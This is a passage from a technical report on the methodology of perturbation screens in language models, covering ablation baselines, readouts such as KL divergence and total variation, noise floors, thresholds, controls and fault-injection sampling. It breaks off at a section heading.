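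The experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Ann gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Tom". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the typical damage from zeroing was spoofing. The best constant also gave a ranking of components closer to that from a more careful test, which replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that test was 0.907 for the best constant, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

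Both the best constant and the mean can make an important component look unimportant. If every prompt in a task has the same answer, a constant can supply that answer in the component's place. The prompts therefore have to vary in whatever the component is supposed to compute.

Other comparisons show that how much harm zeros do depends on the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced half of the numbers that attention heads pass to their output matrices. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, 49.7% with means and 51.3% with each number's most common value. Values from random text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. Most of these numbers are spread evenly around zero, which explains why the first three replacements gave similar results. The distributions of a few have two peaks away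 from zero, so their mean may be a value they rarely take.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found the same dependence. In five of seven models, average activations were close to zero, and the performance drops from zeroing and from mean replacement correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Much of the evidence against zeroing comes from GPT-2, including Li and Janson's figures above, which may therefore overstate the problem for newer models. However, zeroing can still cause a collapse when only a few values are far from zero, as with the massive activations in Llama 2.

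Spoofing can also make a model look better. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a small set of components and replaced all the others. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% with resampling. Most of what a model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing the other components removes this effect, so the token can score higher than it does in the intact model.

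Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on a single scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs in one fact, and record a neuron's activation on both. Let a be the activation on the current statement, a′ the activation on its partner and v the new value. Then

dose = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the other statement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it has different effects on the two statements, neither of which the researcher chose. On the true statement, the dose is (0 − 4) / 2 = −2, which reverses the neuron's signal and overshoots the value for "false". On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 4)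 / (−2) = +2, which exaggerates the existing signal for "false".

### From activations to weights

These experiments edited activations, so only part of what they show applies to a weight screen, namely that removing a constant the model relies on is dangerous. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to a few extreme weights in the MLP of the second layer. Large weights in Gate and Up produce extreme neuron outputs on certain tokens, and large weights in Down pass these on to the two residual coordinates where the massive activations appear.

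Knocking out weights at the start of this chain has much the same effect as zeroing the massive activations. *House of Cards* zeroed the five top-ranked rows of Gate and Up at this point in Llama 3 8B, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.75 to 104.57. Zeroing all the other rows of the two matrices raised it only to 10.15. A knockout screen would therefore flag these five rows on almost any prompt, even though their contribution is largely constant.

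Mean replacement is harder to carry over to weights, because setting a unit's weights to their average doesn't make its output average. Trained weights are positive about as often as negative, so their mean is close to zero. When Roll and colleagues replaced weights in Gemma 3 1B with the mean of the whole matrix, the new values had only 0.2% of the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the originals. The shift in next-token predictions, measured by KL divergence, typically differed by about 2% from the shift after zeroing. With row and column means, it differed by about 17% and 55% respectively, and the generated text also differed more. Roll and colleagues conclude that their results do not depend on using exactly zero. The test cannot rule out spoofing, though, because replacing weights with the matrix mean is almost the same as zeroing them.

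The following method is closer to mean activation replacement, but it is derived here and not taken from a source. Let T be the unit's original weights, x the inputs they read and x̄ the average of those inputs over a sample of text. The unit contributes T · x to the output. Setting the weights to zero and adding the fixed vector T · x̄ to the output keeps the average contribution and removes only the part that varies, T · (x − x̄). Llama's matrices have no bias terms, so the experimenter would have to add one to hold this vector.

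Even this would not reproduce the experiment on massive activations, because Sun and colleagues restored the mean only on the tokens where the extreme values occur, whereas a bias acts on every token. A value of 2,557 on one token in a text of 4,096 tokens averages about 0.6 per token. A bias of that size would give the first token far too little and every other token a value it does not normally receive.

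Activation experiments can also take the replacement value from a different prompt, so that it is one the component does produce. Hanna and colleagues knew of no similar technique for weights. The closest method is copying weights from another checkpoint, as *Weight Patching* did.

### Scaling, masking and noise

Multiplying a unit's weights by a factor s changes its contribution by s − 1 times the original. Setting s to 0.5 halves the signal, setting it to 0 removes the signal (a knockout), and setting it to −1 reverses the signal. Scaling is easy to interpret at the unit's own output because it changes only the amount of a signal the model already uses.

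The new value may still produce a signal that later layers can't process correctly. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* altered one normalisation weight in Llama 2 13B, for coordinate 2,100 near the start of the model. Multiplying the weight by ten raised perplexity from 5.87 to 4,363. Resetting it to its initial value before training, normally 1 for this kind of weight, raised perplexity to 83,224. If more amplification does more damage, the trained weight must have been below 0.1, so both edits strengthened the signal without removing any of it. The model depended on that coordinate staying small at that point. According to *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, perturbing the weight for the same coordinate one layer earlier had no effect.

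Roll and colleagues weakened units by zeroing a random 25, 50 or 75% of a matrix's weights. Zeroing each weight with probability p multiplies it by 1 − p on average and adds random noise around that average. The norm of the change is about √p times the norm of the original weights, so zeroing a random quarter of the weights changes the matrix about half as much as a full knockout does. Scaling every weight down by a quarter changes it only a quarter as much as a full knockout.

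Adding noise to weights leaves the old values in place underneath. Li and Janson similarly call noise on activations a partial ablation, because the altered value still depends on the prompt. If noise in one unit changes the behaviour, the model is sensitive to disturbance there, but it may still have the unit's information. Replacing weights with random ones is harsher, since it deletes the old signal and adds a false one. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions* did this to one coordinate at a time, across all layers of Llama 2 13B. Replacing the weights at either of the two coordinates with massive activations did by far the most damage, while replacing them at two coordinates chosen at random did almost none.

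### What overwriting a tile does

The definition of matrix multiplication is enough to work out how strong a false signal an overwritten tile sends. The derivation comes from no source. Let the tile cover rows R and columns C of a matrix W, and let S be the sum of the inputs x(j) over the columns in C. Before the change, the tile adds the sum over j in C of W(i, j) · x(j) to each output i in R. After every entry becomes the constant c, it adds c · S instead. So

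change in output i = c · S − Σ over j in C of W(i, j) · x(j)

The second term is the old weights' contribution, and a knockout only removes it. The first term is new, and it is the same for all 64 outputs in R. When c is much larger than the old weights, the change to the matrix is nearly rank one, so it adds approximately a multiple of the same vector for every token. That vector has a one at each of the 64 outputs and zeros elsewhere, and the sum of the token's inputs sets the multiple.

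Suppose that the old weights have a typical size of 0.02 and random signs, that c is 1, and that the inputs are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A sum of 64 such inputs has a typical size of √64 = 8, so the overwrite changes each output by about 8, and a knockout changes it by about 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. The overwrite is fifty times stronger because c is fifty times the typical size of the old weights. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, the intact output has a typical size of 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28, so the knockout changes each output by about an eighth of its usual size, and the overwrite by about six times its usual size.

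| New value of the tile | Old signal | False signal | Typical change per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each old weight | Half remains | None | 0.08 |
| A random half of the weights zeroed | Half remains on average | Random distortion | 0.11 |
| Zero | Removed | None from the tile itself | 0.16 |
| Old weights plus noise of size 0.02 | Remains | Random | 0.16 |
| Constant 0.1 | Removed | One fixed pattern | 0.82 |
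| Constant 1 | Removed | One fixed pattern | 8.0 |

The fiftyfold ratio also depends on the inputs. If all 64 inputs equal 1, S is 64 and the overwrite is about 400 times stronger than the typical knockout. If the inputs add up to zero, the false signal disappears and the overwrite has exactly the same effect as a knockout. Reversing the sign of c reverses the false signal but doesn't change the deletion, so if the maximum and minimum are equal and opposite, the average of their effects on the matrix's output equals the effect of a knockout.

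The effect then depends on the matrix. In Gate, the output passes through SiLU, which turns 8 into almost exactly 8 and −8 into about −0.003. If S is positive, overwriting with a large positive value holds 64 neurons open, while a large negative value shuts them off, much like a knockout of all 64. A negative S swaps the two results. Maximum and minimum overwrites in Gate can therefore have different kinds of effect, even when they are equally strong.

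Hu and colleagues found that in most cases extreme values changed the output several orders of magnitude more often than zeros did. The extreme values disturbed the model much more strongly, which probably explains the difference, so their counts are not evidence that overproducing a signal reveals more about a model than removing it.

### Perturbations of unequal strength

The maximum of a matrix is a single weight, which may be far from the tile under test and unrepresentative of the other weights. *WaterSIC* (2026) found that the values in most of Llama 2 7B's matrices closely follow a Gaussian curve, but one extreme value would hardly affect that fit. For a perfectly Gaussian matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, standard theory puts the expected maximum at about 5.3 standard deviations. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, that maximum is about 0.11, and an overwrite would be about five times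 as strong as a knockout. A single outlier of 1 in the same matrix would make every maximum overwrite about fifty times as strong as a knockout, even in tiles that don't contain the outlier.

Training produces such outliers. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) describes how most weights stay close to their starting distribution while isolated weights move far outside it. In Llama 2 7B, An and colleagues found the weights that were most extreme relative to their column averages in the Down matrices of the second layer and the last two layers. *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (2026) found that typical sizes vary too, with the standard deviation of attention weights differing from layer to layer.

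The extreme value can differ greatly between models. *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (Qin, 2024) reported that the largest absolute weight in the first layer's V matrix was 93 in Llama 3 70B, 0.07 in Llama 2 70B and 0.05 in Llama 3 8B. Overwriting weights with the extreme value would therefore use a constant more than a thousand times larger in Llama 3 70B than in either of the other models. Most of the outliers in Llama 3 70B are in its first few layers, so the screen would also perturb early layers far more than late ones. *KronQ* (2026) confirmed that these outliers cluster in particular input columns of the first layer's Q matrix, and that Llama 2 70B has a much milder version of the pattern.

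Within one matrix, the maximum and minimum may also differ in size. If the maximum is 1 and the minimum is −0.1, overwriting with the maximum sends a false signal ten times as strong as overwriting with the minimum. The matrix may then seem especially sensitive to increases only because the increases were larger. Some matrices in the screen by Hu and colleagues responded mainly to one of the two extremes, and this difference in size could be part of the reason.

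### Making the tests comparable

A simple remedy is to base the new value on the tile's own weights. Let r be the tile's root-mean-square weight, the square root of its average squared weight. Adding k · r to every entry, or subtracting it from every entry, changes the tile by exactly k times its own norm. With r = 0.02 and k = 1, every weight moves by 0.02 in the same direction, regardless of the largest weight in the matrix. The shift leaves the old signal in place, so it tests only the effect of adding a false signal. A separate knockout can test the effect of deleting the old one.

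Equal changes to weights can still produce unequal changes in output, because some units receive much larger inputs than others. To correct for this, the experimenter can measure how far each perturbation moves the matrix's output on the actual prompts, divide by the output's normal size, and adjust k until the ratio is the same for every unit.

Using several strengths shows whether a behaviour changes gradually or only past some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose to an important neuron and measured how neurons and other components later in the model responded. Between −1 and +1, most responses were close to a straight line. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so a very strong perturbation would give a poor estimate of what a mild one does. Each extra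 strength requires another pass over the units, so it would take less compute to screen everything at one moderate strength and then test only the hits and a sample of the misses at several others. Ranking units by the lowest strength that makes each one a hit would then be fairer than ranking them at a single extreme value.

Researchers can also match perturbations by their effect on the model. Roll and colleagues wanted to know whether damage to MLP matrices produces different symptoms from damage to attention matrices, or just more of them. In two models, they paired 96 MLP lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that had shifted the next-token predictions by nearly the same amount. The symptom profiles still differed by a median of 28.3 percentage points. Some of that difference is noise, because a separate check with fewer symptoms found an average difference of 13.5 points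 when only the random choice of zeroed weights changed. Key and MLP matrices differed by 17.3 points in the same check, so only a modest part of the difference can be attributed to the type of matrix.

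## Measuring the change: prompts, readouts, thresholds and controls

Even when every perturbation has the same strength, the number of hits depends on the readout and the prompts. With a sensitive readout, nearly every unit may count as a hit, while a coarse one misses all but the most destructive changes. Perturbing a unit can change the output only on prompts where the model uses that unit, so a screen for weights that support legal knowledge needs questions about law. It also needs questions about other subjects to test whether those weights matter specifically for law.

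### What each readout misses

The simplest readout compares the generated text with the baseline and counts any difference as a hit. It needs no scoring, but it treats a changed comma the same as gibberish.

Word-overlap similarity measures how much two outputs differ. Let a and b list how often each word appears in the two outputs. Their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), is 1 if the outputs use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Word order has no effect, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a similarity of 1. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have a similarity of 0.89, while a sentence and its faithful paraphrase can have a much lower similarity.

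A task score, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, is closer to what most people want to know. But it changes only when an answer does, and changes can cancel out. If a perturbed model loses 30 correct answers out of 500 and gains 30 others, its score stays the same although 60 answers have changed. Reporting gains and losses separately shows these changes. The score also depends on format, since a model that can still produce the right answer but no longer replies with a single letter may get no marks. Task scores and word overlap can therefore give very different results. In one matrix of Zephyr, Hu and colleagues found tiles that, when perturbed, badly disrupted descriptive text but left all 21 multiple-choice answers unchanged.

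The remaining two readouts use the model's probabilities. Both models read the same fixed text, a procedure called teacher forcing, so an early difference cannot send the rest of the text in another direction. Let the text have T tokens, and let p_t(v) and q_t(v) be the probabilities that the intact and the altered model give to token v at position t. If x_t is the token that actually comes next, the cross-entropy loss of the intact model is

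CE = −(1/T) · Σ over t of log p_t(x_t)

and the readout is the altered model's loss minus this one. It shows whether the model got better or worse at predicting the text. However, it uses only the probability of the actual next token, and the average can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at two positions, and the altered model gives it 0.8 at one and 0.3125 at the other. Since 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.5 × 0.5, the loss is identical. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found this kind of cancellation in compressed models, whose log-probabilities looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. It recommends reporting a divergence as well.

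The usual choice is the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution at each position:

KL = (1/T) · Σ over t of Σ over v of p_t(v) · log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) )

In the example above, if the vocabulary has only two tokens, the average KL is about 0.15, so it detects the change that the loss missed. KL can't show whether the predictions got better or worse, or which ability suffered. It is also very small for some changes in the probability of rare events that may matter. If a token becomes a thousand times more likely, rising from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL at that position is only about 0.001.

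KL values are also hard to compare between different texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models and measured how often the most probable token changed. On a given model and text, this rate grew roughly with the square root of KL, and nine very different kinds of perturbation followed the same curve to within 5.5%. But the rate per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and texts.

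The main reason is that KL is an average over tokens, and the square root of an average differs from an average of square roots. Suppose one text has 100 tokens, each with a KL of 0.01. Another also has 100 tokens, but four have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have a KL of zero. The average is 0.01 in both. If each token's chance of changing is proportional to the square root of its KL, the first text will have five times as many changes, because 100 × √0.01 = 10 and 4 × √0.25 = 2.

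Total variation avoids this problem:

TV = (1/T) · Σ over t of ½ · Σ over v of |p_t(v) − q_t(v)|

The rate of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models measured on different models and texts. When the rates of changed tokens in a pair differed by at least 10%, KL ranked the pair in the wrong order in 11% of cases, and total variation did so in 1%. In a test on three more models, the ratio of changed tokens to total variation stayed within its expected range for 37 of 38 compressed copies, although on code it fell below one for two of the models. KL works well enough for ranking the units of one model on one text, but total variation is safer for comparing models or tasks.

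### Why "the text differs" is such a sensitive test

Suppose that a perturbation changes the chosen token with probability p at each step. The chance that an output of n tokens contains at least one difference is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of a change per token | Outputs of 150 tokens that differ | Outputs of 300 tokens that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 26% |
| 1% | 78% | 95% |

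These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a source. They show that a change too small for any reader to notice can produce a hit about one time in seven, and that doubling the output length nearly doubles the number of such hits. Hu and colleagues limited outputs to 150 tokens for some prompts and 300 for others, so raw hit counts are not directly comparable between the two groups.

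Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed fixes the random numbers but not the tokens. A simple sampling method lays the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability, and picks the one where a random number falls. Suppose "red" spans 0 to 0.600 and "blue" the rest, and a perturbation raises the probability of "red" to 0.601. With the same seed, both models draw the same number, but if it falls between 0.600 and 0.601, the intact model writes "blue" and the altered one writes "red". This happens at one token in a thousand, the 0.1% in the table.

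Other ways of sampling have the same weakness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A tiny change in a score can therefore change which token is picked when the top two totals are nearly equal. With any sampling method, the probability of picking a different token after the change is at least the total variation distance between the token distributions before and after it.

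Always taking the most probable token removes the random draw, but a small change to the model can still alter which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. If Felicio's ratio holds for very small changes, a total variation of 0.001 would change about one token in a thousand. Once one token differs, later tokens are predicted from the altered text and may be quite different, so the difference in the final text is a poor guide to the size of the original effect.

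Karvonen and colleagues generated text with one setup, then ran the original Llama 3.1 8B on it and checked at each position whether the model would have produced the same token. Text from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, using the same seed, matched 92% of the time. Text from the original weights with the wrong seed matched only 76% of the time, yet the average cross-entropy moved only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the text was about as probable as before.

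The original weights with the right seed matched on about 99% of tokens rather than all of them, because generating a text token by token and reading it in one pass involve slightly different arithmetic. Even at a mismatch rate of 0.5%, the smallest that rounds to 1%, more than half of 150-token outputs would contain a difference.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a readout varies when the weights stay the same. Most of it comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

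*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, always taking the most probable token, and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

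Thinking Machines found that such differences come mainly from changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, rather than from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many people believe. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Identical batches give identical results. After the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were the same, but a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

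Changing the hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, a reasoning model with seven billion weights gave answers that differed between setups on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, this fell to 2.2%. In one case, the intact model's most likely word was "know" under one setup (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" under another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know").

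Task scores can vary as much. On a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. An experimenter who ran the baseline on one machine and the altered models on another could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a knockout.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured variation in token probabilities instead of text. They ran exam questions 50 times alongside changing sets of other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was similar on four kinds of GPU and in models from 270 million to 12 billion weights. It was largest for probabilities in the middle of the range, because under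 the softmax function a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 and 0.01δ when p is 0.99. Prompts on which the model is nearly certain therefore have a lower noise floor, but small perturbations are also harder to detect on them.

The noise floor can be exactly zero if the hardware, software and batches stay fixed. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that produced the same scores and tokens, bit for bit, in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU. Between different types of GPU, the scores differed by about one part in ten million.

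When the noise floor is zero, any difference must come from the perturbation, but it may still be trivial. Felicio found that BF16 rounds scores so coarsely that the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps. A tiny change can break such a tie, and ties accounted for most of the changed tokens at the smallest perturbations. Computing the final scores with 32-bit numbers removes most of these ties.

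### Setting a threshold

A threshold should come from measurements on the unaltered model. One way to set it has four steps:

1. Run the unaltered model many times under every condition that occurs in the screen, such as all the batch sizes and GPU types.
2. Compute the readout for each run against the stored baseline.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and read off the threshold. With 10,000 runs, the tenth-largest value gives a rate of about 0.1%.
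4. Check the rate on fresh runs.

Karvonen and colleagues set thresholds in a similar way to detect whether a company is running the model it advertises. They chose thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on runs with the correct model, then tested them on separate tokens. The thresholds depended heavily on which runs counted as correct. For one Qwen model, switching to another standard program changed the output about as much as storing part of the attention computation in 8 bits. Including runs from the second program in the baseline would have made the threshold too high to detect the 8-bit change.

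If repeated runs never differ, this procedure gives a threshold of zero, and any difference in the readout, however small, counts as a hit. It is then better to base the threshold on the effect of a change the experimenter is willing to ignore, such as random noise in the weights about as large as their rounding error, so that only larger effects count as hits.

Averaging over more text lowers the noise floor. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit weights reliably within about 300 tokens, while the subtler 8-bit change took several thousand. For some units, no practical amount of text is enough. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the noise floor of their cross-entropy measurements at about 0.000001. They found that 66 of the 86 nonzero input weights to the verbs-of-speech neuron in the sparse story model had effects too small to measure. A screen should record such units as unmeasured,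 not as having no effect.

### A million tests

Llama 2 7B contains about 1.6 million tiles of 64 by 64 weights. If none of them had an effect, a screen of every tile with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,600 hits.

In a more realistic case, again with invented numbers, 1,000 units matter and the test detects 80% of them, or 800. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test also flags 999 of the other 999,000 units, so more than half of the 1,799 hits are false.

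The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable chance of a false hit by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false hit in a million tests to at most 5%, each test needs a false-positive rate of 0.05 / 1,000,000, or one in 20 million. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. It sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the unit has no effect. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 1,000,000, and accepts the first k tests as hits. If it accepts 1,000 hits, their p-values can be as high as one in 20,000.

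Both methods need p-values that are hard to measure. Ten thousand runs of the unaltered model are too few to show whether a result would occur once in 20 million runs. Testing the hits again is often easier. In the example, retesting all 1,799 hits at the same threshold would leave about one false hit and 640 true ones, and would add less than 0.2% to the computation.

This works only if the second test has new noise, so it should use new prompts and seeds. With the same prompt, seed and hardware, a deterministic model will reproduce a false hit exactly.

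### Controls

A threshold based on repeated runs can show that a unit has an effect. A screen also needs comparisons with other units to show that the unit is special, and with other tasks to show that it serves a particular ability.

| Control | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random units in the same layer | This unit is critical, when damage anywhere in the layer would do the same |
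| Matched controls, equal in number and size | These weights are special, when any change that large would have the same effect |
| Next-ranked units | The top few units form a distinct group, when importance falls off gradually |
| Unrelated tasks | The unit serves one ability, when the model needs it for all text |
| Held-out prompts | The unit supports an ability, when it only affects the wording of the tested prompts |
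| Several seeds | The unit caused the result, when one random draw did |
| Several strengths | A unit with no hit has no role, or a hit at an extreme value reflects normal use |

A good control matches the number of weights changed, the norm of the change and, where possible, the matrix and the size of its inputs. The super experts in Qwen3 had a larger effect than random experts from the same layers, which is a simpler control.

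A matched control can also show that the choice of weights hardly matters. Felicio compared compression methods, including rounding and pruning, with random noise in the weights. These all work in very different ways, but at the same KL divergence, each compression method changed the gap between the top two tokens by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as the noise did. Without this comparison, a researcher might have attributed the effect to something particular about one method.

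Removing the next-ranked units tests whether a group's cut-off is meaningful. If removing the top three units ruins the model and removing the next three has no effect, the top three probably do something the others don't. If removing the next three does nearly as much damage, the cut-off was arbitrary.

An unrelated task can be a misleading control if it is much easier than the target task. A knockout that halves a model's mathematics score but leaves simple spelling intact may have caused general damage that only the harder task reveals. Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one unit impairs mathematics but not spelling and damage to another does the opposite, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

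Held-out prompts should differ from the original ones as much as the claim requires. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their rules on new text from the same corpus as the original, so the surviving rules may still fail on other kinds of text. For a claim about legal knowledge, new questions in the same multiple-choice format would not show whether the unit handles law or multiple-choice questions.

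A screen needs several seeds, both for sampling text and for choosing what to damage. Hu and colleagues ran one programming prompt with two seeds. The two resulting maps were more alike than those from any other pair of experiments on Llama 2, but one pattern in them was clearly stronger with one seed than with the other.

### A checklist for published screens

1. How much did the readout vary when the unaltered model ran repeatedly under the same conditions as the screen?
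2. How many hits would the chosen threshold produce by chance, given the number of tests?
3. Does the study report the size of each effect, or only the number of hits?
4. If the readout is generated text, were the outputs equally long, and did a second readout on fixed text agree?
5. Did the hits recur with new prompts and new seeds?
6. Did equally large changes to other weights in the same layer do less damage?
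7. Which other tasks did the perturbation leave intact, and were they hard enough to reveal general damage?
8. Do the hits persist at a strength that leaves the model within its normal range?

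## Coverage: which weights, prompts and combinations were tested

A unit may be missing from a list of hits because nobody tested it, because the model didn't use it on any of the prompts, or because another unit made up for its loss. Coverage of weights, prompts and combinations should therefore be considered separately. Hu and colleagues altered every tile of seven matrices in all 32 layers of two models, but they used at most seven sets of prompts per model and altered only one tile at a time.

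### Counting tiles and GPU-hours

The compute needed for such a screen can be estimated from the matrix sizes; the estimate here is this report's own calculation. In Llama 2 7B, the Q, K, V and O matrices have 64 × 64 = 4,096 tiles each, and the Gate, Up and Down matrices have 172 × 64 = 11,008 each. That makes 49,408 tiles per layer and 1,581,056 over 32 layers. Overwriting every tile once with the maximum and once with the minimum takes about 3.16 million runs per prompt. Assuming each run takes three seconds, one prompt needs about 2,600 GPU-hours.

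These counts leave out about 262 million weights, or 4% of the model. Nearly all of them are in the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the unembedding. Only 266,240 are normalisation weights, but leaving them out may matter most, because changing a single normalisation weight ruined the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

A tile screen measures the weights it includes only in groups of 4,096, so opposite effects within a tile can cancel out. The share of tiles that are hits is also a poor guide to the share of weights that matter. For example, when 1% of tiles are hits, the important weights make up 1% of the total if every weight in those tiles matters, but 0.00024% if each of those tiles contains only one important weight.

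### Estimating the hit rate from a sample

A random sample is enough if the question is how many tiles are hits, and not which ones. Engineers who test chips have the same problem, because a complex circuit can fail in far more ways than anyone can simulate. *Statistical Fault Injection*, a paper on hardware reliability, proposed a way to calculate how many faults to inject for a chosen margin of error and level of confidence. The standard formula is

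n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p(1 − p)))

where N is the number of possible tests, n the number to run, e the margin of error, and p the expected share of hits. The constant t depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. If nothing is known about p, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For 1,581,056 tiles and a margin of one percentage point, n is then about 16,500. At three seconds per run, that is 14 GPU-hours.

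The required sample size depends much more on the margin of error than on the size of the model. Even with infinitely many tiles, n would be only about 16,600. Hu and colleagues analysed 127,350 hits from one prompt on Llama 2, about 4% of the 3.16 million tests. At that rate (p = 0.04), a margin of one percentage point requires only about 2,600 tiles, but the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 5%. A margin of a tenth of a point requires about 220,000 tiles.

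Sampling also saves much less work when the experimenter wants a separate rate for each matrix. With p = 0.5 and a margin of one point again, the formula requires 3,287 of the 4,096 tiles in an attention matrix and 6,626 of the 11,008 in an MLP matrix. Over all 224 matrices, these samples add up to two-thirds of the full screen.

More elaborate sampling can reduce the number of faults that need testing. *TreeFI* (2026) describes a method that plans the sample using the weights' values, which it can read without running the model. On a small image-recognition network, it needed 79,426 injected weight faults, compared with 753,050 for ordinary statistical sampling. The failure rates from the two methods differed by far less than the one-point target. Like ordinary sampling, the method estimates how often faults cause failures but does not list the weights responsible.

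### Random faults in language models

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, used random fault injection to study how much harm hardware errors do to three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in either a stored weight or an activation. They ran ten trials for every question in 13 benchmarks, using about 3,000 GPU-hours.

Flipping a bit overwrites a weight with a new value, and the size of the change depends heavily on which bit is flipped. The models stored weights as 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. For a weight of 0.02, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by less than 0.1%, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1,311.

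Weight faults during prompt processing lowered average accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9% on a set of school science questions, and from 42.4% to 38.2% on a programming test. These averages could result from many slightly harmful faults or from a few that ruined the model. If a ruined model guesses at random among four options, such faults in fewer than 3% of trials would explain the whole drop on the science questions.

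Huang and colleagues also compared parts of the models using faults in activations. Accuracy stayed stable when the fault was in an early or middle layer and fell when it was in the last three or four, where little of the network remains to correct the error. Within the last layer, faults in the output of Down did the most damage. However, a layer that is robust to the average fault can still contain some of the model's most critical weights. An and colleagues traced the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to a few weights in its second layer.

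Other fault-injection work provides less evidence about stored weights. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that error-correcting memory protects the weights and injects errors only into the computation. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flips bits in a GPU's registers while the GPU executes individual instructions.

### Why sampling misses rare weights

Suppose six of a model's 3.8 billion weights are critical. Testing a million weights chosen at random gives about a 0.16% chance of including one of the six (1,000,000 × 6 / 3,800,000,000). A 95% chance of including at least one requires testing about 1.5 billion weights, and a 95% chance of including all six requires testing nearly the whole model.

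A sample without hits is therefore only weak evidence that there are no critical weights. By a standard rule, if n random tests produce no hits, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million tests without a hit put the rate below about three in a million, which still allows for as many as about 11,400 critical weights in a model of this size.

A screen can instead search only where hits are likely, but it may miss hits elsewhere. *ISimDL* (2023) compares random sampling with an existing directed method for testing faults in neural networks. Random sampling could reach every possible fault, but most of the faults it drew caused no error. About 80% of the faults tested with the directed method caused errors, but the method reached only about 20% of the possible faults. For language models, gradients and activation spikes can guide the search.

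### Searching by halves

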